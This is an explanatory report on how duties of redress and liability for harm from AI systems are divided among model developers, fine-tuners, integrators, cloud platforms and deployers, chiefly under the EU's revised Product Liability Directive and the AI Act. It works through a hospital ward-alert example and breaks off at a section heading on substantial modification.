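# Assigning Duties of Redress Across AI Supply Chains

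## Which firms stand behind an AI system, and what does redress require of them?

An AI supply chain is the group of firms and institutions that together train, adapt, sell and use one AI system. Many organisations that rely on AI did not build it. A hospital, for instance, may buy a product from a software company that rents a general-purpose model from a bigger firm. Such a model can serve many different tasks and is usually a large language model. Another company may have trained the model further on medical text before it reached the software company. Firms work this way because only a handful of companies have the data, hardware and staff to train the largest models, and for most others renting is far cheaper than building.

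When an AI system harms somebody, redress should follow, and it has four parts: investigating the harm, explaining it to the person affected, compensating that person and correcting the fault. If one firm both builds and uses the system, all four duties fall to that firm, and the only dispute is whether it owes them. In a supply chain, there is also a dispute about which firm owes them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) connects this dispute with an older worry about computing, the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a system that blame passes from one to the next and may end up with nobody. The law assigns duties differently depending on the part of redress, the country and the kind of harm, and it can place a duty on a firm that lacks the means to perform it.

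### What each firm controls and what it can know

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that an organisation builds in-house, systems that call another company's model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for a particular customer. A long chain can include both an API and a custom adaptation, which brings the number of parties to four or five.

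The model developer trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. It decides what goes into training, which versions stay on sale and when updates go out, and it knows a good deal about how the model tends to fail. But as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, it does not know how customers will use the model. A developer can document a known bias in its training data, but it probably cannot predict how the resulting risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

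A fine-tuner trains an existing model further for a narrower use, such as reading clinical notes. It picks the additional data and tests the result, but it usually knows little about the choices behind the original training. If the developer hosts the model, a later change to the underlying model can make those tests out of date.

The integrator builds a product or application on a model made by someone else. It shapes much of what a user experiences, including the instructions added to each request, the threshold for raising an alarm, and the screen where the alarm appears. The deployer is the institution or business that uses the finished system in its own work. It decides on whom to use the system and with what consequences, and it sees the results, but it may not know about weaknesses that firms further up the supply chain have already found. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026),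 a proposal on software that infers people's states of mind, divides the evidence along the same lines. The developer can supply evidence about the model, but the institution has to check whether the system works for its own purpose and population, and neither kind of evidence can replace the other. The proposal concerns a narrow use of AI, but this point also applies fairly well to medicine or hiring.

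A cloud platform often sits between the developer and its customers, hosting models from many developers on its own machines. Its role matters most for record-keeping. On Amazon Bedrock, the hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS runs its own copy of each developer's software. Developers cannot access the service's logs or what customers sent and received, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. Customers can choose to have nothing stored where the model allows it, according to AWS's *Data retention* page. For three recent Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), AWS normally keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not pass them to Anthropic. A developer whose model fails on such a platform therefore cannot look up the failed request. If the complaint arrives two months later, the only surviving record may be whatever the integrator or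 the deployer chose to log.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why even a diligent deployer can miss a risk. Upstream firms may withhold what they know for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of parts and appear only once the deployer puts the whole system into use. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete picture.

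The ability to fix problems is just as scattered. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, which the developer can limit in the model more reliably than product makers can by each adding their own safeguard. Brown therefore wants deployers to have channels for reporting problems back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them.

The terms for these roles vary. The EU AI Act uses "provider" for whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A model developer can therefore be the provider of a model, and an integrator the provider of a system. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model, while the Act uses the term for the institution that uses the system. A firm's role can also change, since a firm that modifies a system can become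 its provider.

Public reports do not always show who held which role, either. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had two language models apply the Act's definitions to records of AI incidents. The models agreed more closely on who the provider was (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) than on who the deployer was (0.66 to 0.84).

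### What real supply chains look like

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to map relationships between organisations. They started with 36 organisations that supply models, searched month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and had a language model extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, mostly news stories, press releases and company blogs. After they removed unclear relationships and rarely mentioned names, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained. A link can be a supply of models or chips, but also an investment or a partnership, and a relationship reported in several months counts several times.

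Large firms in the AI supply chain often hold several roles. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs a chatbot. Models also reach firms through intermediaries. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models licensed through Microsoft's cloud, and IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger model. Someone harmed by one of those applications would have at least three companies to ask about it: the client, IBM and OpenAI.

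The ties on the map are also concentrated, with the most connected tenth of the 1,204 companies that have ties concerning models accounting for about 85% of those ties. Counting only supply relationships, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI. A fault in one model can therefore affect many products, most of whose makers are small customers of a very large supplier.

Some of the map's gaps matter especially for redress. Private agreements leave no public trace, the searches were in English, and about 80% of the links rest on a single document. The counts show how often documents report a link, not how much money or traffic passes through it. The individual entries look reliable. When Cen and colleagues checked 50 at random, they confirmed 45 in full and could no longer check the sources of four others. But coverage is thinner further from the big developers, and a hospital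 that buys a ward product is far from them. The study is good evidence that supply runs through several firms and that a few of them dominate it, but it doesn't show how many clinical products have three firms behind them and how many have one.

### The four parts of redress

Investigating means establishing what the system received, what it produced, which version was running and what people did with the output. Explaining means giving the affected person an account they can understand and, if necessary, contest. Compensating means paying money for the loss. Correcting means dealing with the fault by withdrawing the system, restoring an earlier version or retraining the model.

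Redress can't begin until somebody notices the harm, and firms seldom disclose it voluntarily. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the US-listed companies that provided or deployed the AI systems involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Hopkins and colleagues sort the responses to harm differently. Recourse halts the harm, repair aims to return the harmed party to an earlier state, reparation compensates, and prevention heads off the harm before it occurs. Most of correction falls under recourse, repair and prevention, which usefully separate switching a faulty system off from mending it. Investigation and explanation have no heading of their own. Instead, they treat recognition of the harm as a precondition of any redress, and traceability as enabling or blocking it. That may be enough for a firm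 that wants damages from its supplier, but a patient or a rejected job applicant has an interest in the explanation itself, even when no money follows, which is a good reason to count it separately.

Their hypothetical case involves a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model draws on health records, which another company's speech-recognition software helps fill in. An update improves the speech software overall but makes it worse at recognizing a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents dictate them. The sepsis scores drift, doctors respond less to patients at high risk, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. Its maker may not know that the speech company exists. Once it finds out, it can obtain recourse quickly by ignoring dictated notes or asking for the old version of the speech software. Only the speech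 company can repair the speech model, and it has reasons to avoid any remedy that costs it money or exposes its trade secrets. A hospital that switches to a rival sepsis product may meet the same errors if the rival relies on the same notes.

On this account, redress depends on whether the remedy is technically and legally achievable, and whether the parties who must act agree to it or are compelled to. Ownership of the system's components affects both. A single firm that owns every component can trace and repair a fault more easily than a string of independent firms can, but it also controls the evidence and has little incentive to admit anything. Hopkins and colleagues base these predictions on economic reasoning and did not test them against actual disputes.

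### Where the duties come from

A firm can owe redress under regulation, civil liability or a contract. Different people enforce each, and each applies to a firm for a different reason.

Regulation assigns duties to firms according to their role, and public authorities enforce them. Reed and colleagues explain that, under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document training and testing and give information to the firms that adapt their models. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical care. Providers of these systems must report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but need not report them to the public. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, maintain the quality of the input data, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend use if risks emerge. These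 duties help with investigation and correction, but they do not provide compensation to injured people.

Civil liability attaches to a harm, and the injured person enforces it, in court if necessary. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In English law the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss that was sufficiently foreseeable. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless; in product cases the argument moves to whether the product was defective. Where several parties are liable for the same loss, joint and several liability lets the injured person recover the whole of it from any one of them. The party that pays may then have a right of recourse, which is a right to recover some or all of the money from the others. (This has nothing to do with recourse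 in Hopkins's sense.)

These rules affect firms in a supply chain unequally. Very few cases on AI liability have reached the courts in England, where the fullest guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement published in July 2026 by an industry-led body of lawyers. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, but the developer of a general-purpose model will mostly escape liability for uses it could not foresee. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the Taskforce thinks an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has previously issued updates to address risks.

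Liability also varies by country. In England, strict product liability covers AI only when it is inside a physical product such as a robot. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of software and of defective components. The same integrator might therefore be liable for a defect in an EU country without proof of carelessness, but in England only if it was careless.

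Contracts bind the parties that sign them. They are the main way businesses allocate losses among themselves, through warranties (promises about quality), indemnities (promises to cover another party's loss) and limits on liability. These terms can leave an integrator, such as an application developer, in what A&O Shearman calls a "squeezed middle", liable to its customers for more than it can recover from the model developer. Hopkins and colleagues attribute this to market concentration, since a customer with few alternative suppliers has to accept the terms on offer.

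A firm can thus owe one duty without owing another. A model developer may have to give a regulator its documentation without owing a patient a duty of care. In the Taskforce's example, a National Health Service trust could have to compensate a patient for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken every reasonable step, because it cannot delegate its duty to patients. The trust would then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. A cloud platform may have promised its customer that it would keep certain logs, but a patient ordinarily cannot enforce that promise.

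### The hospital example

In an invented case, a developer supplies a general-purpose language model through an API. A fine-tuner adapts the model to clinical notes. An integrator uses the adapted model to build a ward-alert product, which processes the notes that nurses and doctors enter and raises an alert when a patient seems to be getting worse. A hospital buys the product and uses it on its wards. The developer then updates the model. Some time later, the product raises no alert for a deteriorating patient. Treatment comes late, and the patient is injured.

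| Party | What it can change | What it probably has on record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its updates | Versions, its own test results and, if it stores them, the requests sent through the API |
| Fine-tuner | The adaptation to clinical notes | The added training data and the tests it ran before the update |
| Integrator | Instructions to the model, the alert threshold, the ward software | Product logs and complaints from other hospitals |
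| Hospital | Whether and how staff use the product | The patient's notes, the alerts shown and what staff did |

Several explanations fit these facts. The update may have changed how the model handles an abbreviation common on wards. The model may have improved in general, while the fine-tuner's adaptation, designed for the older version, stopped working well with it. The integrator may have set the alert threshold for the old version's scores and never reset it. Or the notes may have been so sparse that no version would have raised an alert, and the ward relied too heavily on the product. Checking even one of these explanations takes records from more than one party. To test the second, for instance, an investigator would want both the developer's old version and the fine-tuner's test data.

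The case leaves open whether the developer announced the update, whether anyone downstream tested it or could have refused it, what the contracts say, and which country the hospital is in, because the legal answer can depend on these facts. If the model had run on a cloud platform instead of the developer's own machines, the platform's retention settings would partly determine whether the failed request was still stored anywhere.

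## Who must pay an injured person under European product liability law?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, sets the EU's strict liability rules for defective products and replaces a directive from 1985. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but rules on disclosure and presumptions make this somewhat easier.

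The new rules cover products first marketed in the EU after 8 December 2026, and products that a business first uses after that date without marketing them. The original text read "after 9 December". Because the 1985 rules continue only for products from before 9 December, neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 fixed the wording.

An EU directive has binding articles and a preamble of numbered recitals, which courts use to interpret the articles. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) discusses AI mostly in its recitals.

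### Software as a product

Article 4 of the new directive includes software in the definition of a product, which settles a long dispute among lawyers over whether the 1985 rules covered it. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription, and the provider of an AI system within the meaning of the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. Information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product.

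A developer might therefore argue that a language model's answer is only information. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) refused to apply product liability to a newspaper that had printed harmful advice. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), by a group of law professors, interprets that ruling narrowly, as protecting a platform that merely displays a user's mistaken home remedy but not one whose AI composes a dangerous recipe from several sources. On this reading, the ruling would not protect most of what a language model produces.

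The directive covers software that a customer rents over the internet but not services as such, and much AI could be described either way. Until the CJEU rules, the European Law Institute tentatively proposes looking at who uses the software under their own authority. Someone who buys a car uses it themselves, while someone who takes a taxi receives a service from a company that uses a car. For software, the Institute would consider who chose it for the task, who decides when to run it, who enters the data and who checks the output. If a hospital uses an AI system to look for cancer, the system is a product when the patient sues its provider, and the hospital's reading of the results is a service when the patient sues the hospital.

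### Is a model behind an API a component?

An integrator's application can be a product even when the model inside it belongs to another firm, so it matters whether the model counts as a component. Under Article 4 of the directive, a component is any item, tangible or not, that forms part of a product or connects with it. The term includes a "related service", which is a digital service the product needs to perform one or more of its functions. One example in the recitals is live traffic data for a navigation system, but an internet connection doesn't count as a related service.

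A model that an application calls through an API fits this definition well, because the application can no longer do its main job if the model stops responding. The model might also count as software in its own right, even if it is accessed through the cloud, but the choice hardly matters for components. The European Law Institute points out that software and services need to be distinguished only for standalone products, because a component can be either. The law firm Freshfields also concludes that the provider of an AI component is liable together with the manufacturer of the final product, and that the claimant can sue either of them directly. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* gives the example of a model built into a car's driving system, whose developer would be liable alongside the carmaker if the model caused the car to hit someone.

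Article 8 makes "the manufacturer of a defective component" liable, and Article 4 defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product. A developer that regards its API as a service could therefore argue that it manufactures nothing. This argument is weak because the legislators deliberately included related services among the components. It is even weaker under Slovakia's new law, where the liable component manufacturers include providers of related digital services, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey of central and south-eastern Europe. The CJEU has not yet ruled on the question.

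The component must also have entered the product within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it integrates the component itself, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. An integrator that writes calls to a model into its own software clearly meets this test. If the application merely lets a hospital plug in a model of the hospital's choosing, the integrator probably isn't liable for the model's defects, because under recital 18 a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection just by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. The patient could then claim from the developer only if the model was a product in its own right, which depends on whether it counts as software or a service.

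### What makes an AI product defective

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so it doesn't depend on how much a particular patient trusted the product. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

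Several details favour claimants. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration. Listing every conceivable failure in the manual does not make an unsafe product safe. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. And if the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court must take into account its failure to do so. A ward-alert product is similar to a smoke alarm. But a single missed patient would not by itself prove a defect, because no alarm catches every case and a court would have to decide how many misses the public must accept.

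A better version of a product does not, by itself, prove that the earlier one was defective. This rule gives developers some protection. Without it, a firm that improved its model every few months would create evidence against itself each time.

The test is much easier to apply to a finished application than to a general-purpose model. People can form a reasonable expectation of a ward alarm, but it is far less clear what they may expect of a model that also writes poems and tax letters. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor quoted by MLex, raises the same difficulty about any program that learns by itself. A developer whose terms forbid medical use could argue that nobody should expect clinical safety from its model. This argument has some force, because the test takes into account how a product is presented. It is much weaker if the developer advertises to hospitals, or knows that integrators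 build hospital products on its model, because clinical use is then foreseeable even if the terms forbid it.

### The order of liable parties

Article 8 of the directive begins with the manufacturer of the defective product. A firm is a manufacturer if it develops or produces the product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on it. An integrator that sells a ward product under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer, even if other firms supply almost all of the product's intelligence. It is also liable for defects in any component integrated into the product within its control. This rule probably helps patients more than any other in the directive, because a patient who can show that the ward product was defective doesn't have to find out whether the fault began in the model, the fine-tuning or the alert screen.

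The manufacturer of a component is also liable if the component was defective and made the product defective. A fine-tuner that supplies an adapted model to the integrator and the model's original developer are both component manufacturers, since software can be a component of other software.

Many large developers are based outside the EU. For them, the directive adds parties that the injured person can reach more easily, without releasing the developer:

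| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Importer, which places a product from outside the EU on the EU market | Whenever the manufacturer of the product or component is outside the EU |
| Authorised representative, which holds a manufacturer's written mandate for specified tasks | In the same cases as the importer |
| Fulfilment service provider, which handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch | Only if the EU has no importer or authorised representative |
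| Distributor | Only if the claimant cannot identify a liable party in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request |
| Online platform through which consumers buy from traders | As for a distributor, if it leads consumers to believe that it, or a trader under its control, supplies the product |

These roles come from trade in physical goods and do not all suit software, which needs no warehousing when it is sold through an API. If an American developer sells access directly to European customers, there may be no separate importer, and the patient would have to rely on an authorised representative or sue abroad. A cloud platform that sells access to the same model from within the EU might be an importer, which is liable outright, or only a distributor, which can avoid liability by naming its supplier. The directive contains no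 specific rule for such platforms. A developer that supplied only an integrator outside the EU could also try to argue that it never placed its model on the EU market, which is a defence under Article 11.

### Why updates keep a firm liable

Under the traditional rule, which Article 11(1)(c) preserves, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This makes sense for a kettle, which the manufacturer no longer controls once it leaves the factory, but would make much less sense for an AI model that its developer can replace overnight.

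Article 11(2) of the directive therefore removes this defence when the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control: software, including updates; a related service; a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety; or a substantial modification. A manufacturer has control of the product even if it only retains the ability to supply updates, directly or through someone else. A developer that hosts its own model retains this ability for as long as it offers the model. So does an integrator that can change its ward software remotely.

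One firm's update can also fall within another firm's control. In an example from the recitals, a manufacturer sells a television with the promise of a video application, which the customer must download from another company. If the application is defective, the television's manufacturer is liable alongside the application's maker, even though the defect arose after the sale. An integrator that builds on a model knowing that the developer updates it automatically has very probably consented to the updates in the same way. It would then be liable to the patient for a change it did not make and may not have noticed.

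The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, but a firm that could have supplied a necessary one cannot defend itself by arguing that the product was safe when new. If a hospital refuses to install a safety update, the missing update is outside the manufacturer's control. Hosted models often create the opposite problem, because the hospital gets the new version whether or not it wants it.

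Control also affects a second defence, the development risk defence. A firm escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a firm's own ignorance is no excuse. The directive applies it to the period of the manufacturer's control as well as to the launch date. If a weakness that nobody could have found in 2027 were well known by 2029, a developer still running the same model then would have difficulty relying on the defence.

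### When the integrator's design is to blame

Article 11(1)(f) gives component manufacturers their own defence. They are not liable if they prove that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. The rule comes from ordinary manufacturing, where, for example, a firm that makes sound bolts to a carmaker's specification should not have to pay for injuries caused by the carmaker using too few.

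For a model developer, the part about design is more useful than the part about instructions, because most integrators give the developer no specifications and take the same model as everybody else. The prompts that an integrator adds to each request are instructions to the model, not to the developer, and would more naturally count as part of the product's design. The same applies to the threshold for raising an alert, the choice of which notes to send, and a decision to leave out human review. If the model returned a reasonable risk score and the ward software suppressed the alert, the developer should escape liability.

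The developer's defence is weaker when both firms contributed to the defect. Suppose an integrator sets a sensible threshold and an update then shifts all the scores downward. The threshold is part of the design, but it became wrong only because the model changed. The developer has to prove that the defect is attributable to the design, and the directive does not specify how much the design must have contributed. A court could reasonably hold that a developer that changes its scores without notice has not met this burden. The developer would have a considerably stronger defence if it had announced the change months earlier and kept the old version available.

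A firm that fine-tunes an AI model may also count as a manufacturer. Under Article 8(2), a firm becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it or puts it into service. It avoids liability only if it proves that the defect concerns a part it did not affect. Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law, which for AI includes the AI Act's test. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also alters or increases the danger.

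A developer may still be liable for a model after a customer fine-tunes it. The manufacturer's control includes modifications it authorises. A developer that sells fine-tuning through its own platform authorises the changes its customers make there, at least in general terms, so these changes are arguably within its control. The fine-tuner might also be liable as the manufacturer of an adapted component.

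### Paying for what others did

If two or more firms are liable for the same damage, Article 12(1) of the directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the patient can sue whichever is easiest to reach. The firms then settle recourse among themselves.

Under Article 13, the acts and omissions of people and organisations that aren't liable under the directive don't reduce a manufacturer's liability, even if they contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw, but the rule is general. If a ward product fails to raise an alert and an overworked nurse also misses the signs, the integrator can't deduct the nurse's share from what it owes the patient. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the compensation. A patient in a hospital bed has little opportunity to be at fault, but someone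 using a health application at home could be if they negligently ignore a safety update.

Under Article 15, firms cannot use a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person, and national law may not cap it either. The liability limits in model developers' API terms can still restrict what an integrator recovers from a developer, but not what the injured person recovers from either of them.

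### Free and open-source models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing such software on an open repository does not by itself place it on the market. If a manufacturer then builds the software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects under recital 15, but the original authors are not. An integrator that uses a volunteer project's model in its ward product is therefore the only firm in the chain that the patient can sue for a flaw in the model, unless another firm fine-tuned the model first.

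It is much less certain that the exemption covers the many models that companies release with weights anyone can download. The recitals describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which users may freely run, modify and redistribute. A model may not fit this description if the company restricts how its weights are used or keeps the training code secret. Even under a fully open licence, a free release can be part of a commercial activity, because the directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the data are used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid hosting might argue that the release is separate from the hosting, but it could not be confident of winning.

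### When a deployer counts as a manufacturer

A hospital or business that only uses someone else's AI system is not a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser is responsible under existing law for mistakes in the letters, but has not put a product on the market.

A deployer can, however, become a manufacturer by putting its own name on the system and supplying it to others, or by substantially modifying the system outside the original manufacturer's control and putting the changed version to use. It can also become one by developing a system for its own use, which Article 4 of the directive expressly covers. This includes a public hospital that sells nothing, because the rules also cover products made for a publicly funded service.

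The closest precedent is *Veedfald*, which the CJEU decided in 2001. One Danish hospital had prepared a defective fluid, and another hospital run by the same authority used it in treating a patient. The treatment was a service, but the fluid was a product, so product liability applied. The European Law Institute would extend this reasoning to an institution that develops or commissions software and uses it to deliver a service. It leaves open whether the CJEU would agree when the software and the service are so interwoven that a court can't sensibly judge them separately. A hospital that builds its own ward-alert tool on a rented model should therefore expect a patient to sue it as a manufacturer, though it could argue that the tool is too interwoven with the care to be judged separately.

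### Losses outside the directive

Article 6 of the directive limits compensation to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Compensation covers the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income, and pain and suffering to the extent that national law compensates for it.

Only a human being can be the injured party, although an insurer that has paid that person can take over the claim. The rules do not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for work. The limit is stricter for data, which are excluded if they have any professional use. A freelance photographer who uses a laptop for both work and private purposes could claim for damage to the laptop but not to the client files on it.

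Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves support a claim under the directive, which excludes many of the harms that people associate with AI. A job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment system cannot claim, nor can an investor who loses savings through faulty software. The European Law Institute adds manipulation and lost opportunities in life to the harms that will often go uncompensated. These people may still have claims under equality law, data protection law, contract or negligence, which the directive leaves intact. But they lose the main advantage described above, which is that a single manufacturer is liable for the whole product without proof of carelessness.

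The words "by themselves" are important in medicine because the law still covers a patient who is injured when a product used on a hospital ward works worse for their ethnic group. The discriminatory pattern could also help show that the product was defective.

### The hospital example under these rules

The patient in the hospital example suffered a physical injury, which is a kind of loss the directive covers. Assume that the ward product and the model both reached the market after 8 December 2026, and that the hospital's country has put the directive into national law.

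If the update made the product unsafe by causing the model to misread a common ward abbreviation, the integrator is liable because it built the model into its product. The fine-tuner sold its adapted model specifically for clinical notes, so a failure to read them properly would probably make that component defective too. Whether the developer's model is also defective depends on what the public may expect of a general-purpose model reading clinical shorthand. If it is, the developer can't defend itself by arguing that the model was sound at launch, because its own update caused the defect.

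The developer has a better case if the update improved the model generally but the older adaptation stopped working with it, because the model itself may then have no defect. The patient could answer that a developer that permits fine-tuning should foresee how an update will affect adapted versions, since the test for a defect includes a product's foreseeable interaction with other products. The fine-tuner falls under the rule on missing updates because it could have supplied a corrected adaptation and did not. The integrator remains liable for the product as a whole.

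If the integrator never reset an alert threshold that had become unsuitable, the developer and the fine-tuner would both rely on the defence about product design. They would probably succeed if the model's scores were reasonable and the change was announced. Of the three, only the integrator would then have to pay.

The last possibility was that the notes were too sparse for any version to raise an alert. The product might then not be defective, and the patient would have to claim against the hospital under national law, usually for negligence. But ward notes are often hurried and incomplete, and a product that fails on them without telling staff that it lacks information may well be less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

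Causation remains a difficulty in every version. The European Law Institute notes that it can be hard to prove when software only prompts a human decision, and that national law governs many questions of causation. Here the integrator could argue that the staff would not have acted in time even with an alert.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

The directive binds the member states, which must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026. Until a state does so, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Many states will not be ready by the deadline. The table combines Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review of all 27 states from about August, with Wolf Theiss's tracker as of November and Januschewsky's dates for the German parliamentary vote (8 October) and publication (27 October).

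| Position | Member states | Latest information |
|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia | August to December 2026 |
| Bill before parliament | Czech Republic | November 2026 |
| Draft published but not adopted | Austria, Bulgaria, Poland, Romania, Slovenia | November 2026 |
| Draft prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden | August 2026 |
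| First steps only | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia | August 2026 |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | August 2026 |

Some of the states in the last three rows have probably changed status since August. The Dutch bill, for example, was then expected to pass in the autumn. The law firm CMS notes in *Transposition Time* that Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive, although it is outside the EU. A patient in Belfast may therefore have a strict liability claim for faulty standalone software where a patient in London would not.

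If countries pass their national laws late, the directive's protections could never apply to some products. The Polish and Slovenian drafts would keep the old rules for products marketed before the national law takes effect, according to Wolf Theiss, so each month of delay could leave more products without those protections. Bulgaria's draft would avoid this gap by applying to products marketed after 8 December 2026 even if parliament passes it later.

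AI systems often change after they reach the market, which raises a further problem for older products. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an existing product under the new rules. The recitals clearly support this for substantial modifications, including those made by an update or continuous learning, because they treat the modified product as newly marketed. They offer less support for routine updates. A ward product from 2025 could therefore stay under the old law through dozens of small changes and move to the new law after one large one, and the parties might dispute which change that was.

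National laws should differ little, because Article 3 of the directive forbids states to give more or less protection unless the directive allows it. The most important permitted difference for AI concerns the development risk defence, which protects a developer from liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue its long-standing exclusion of the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products and Hungary restricts it for medicines. A developer whose model had an undiscoverable defect might therefore owe compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

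Other differences may not be lawful. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions in technically complex cases. Denmark wants to keep its rule that a distributor is liable unless it proves it did not make the product dangerous. It argues that this is a separate, fault-based form of liability that the directive does not affect. Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether these rules are compatible with the directive.

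## When does a firm that changes an AI system take over its maker's duties?

Under the AI Act, most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must manage its risks, document it and put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Afterwards, the provider must report serious incidents and correct any system that doesn't comply with the Act. If another firm becomes the provider, these duties move to that firm, along with much of the work of investigating and correcting harm. Product liability law governs compensation and has its own test, so one firm may have to correct a system and another to pay compensation.

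An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. This second route applies only if that law requires an independent body to check the product.

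### How another firm becomes the provider

The current rules are in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text with the amendments of July 2026. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other outside firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
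- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This rule expressly covers general-purpose systems such as chat assistants.

Rebranding requires no technical change. It is also the only one of the three for which the text mentions contracts that allocate the obligations differently. The wording does not make clear whether a regulator must respect such a contract or whether it only settles matters between the two firms.

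Article 25(3) has a separate rule for manufacturers of physical and other regulated products. If a high-risk AI system is a safety component of such a product, the manufacturer is the system's provider when the system reaches the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, or enters service under that name later. A company that sells bedside monitors with another firm's AI alarm inside, all under its own brand, is therefore the provider of the alarm.

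The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed this rule. AI that serves only convenience or performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendments also removed machinery from the scope of Article 25. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, but those requirements need not reflect Article 25. Machinery law will therefore determine whether a firm that alters the AI in an industrial robot takes over the maker's duties.

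When one of the three triggers in Article 25(1) applies, the first provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". It must help the new provider, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. It presumably remains the provider of the unchanged copies that its other customers use. It may not know that another firm has replaced it, because the Act does not appear to require that firm to tell it.

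### When is a modification substantial?

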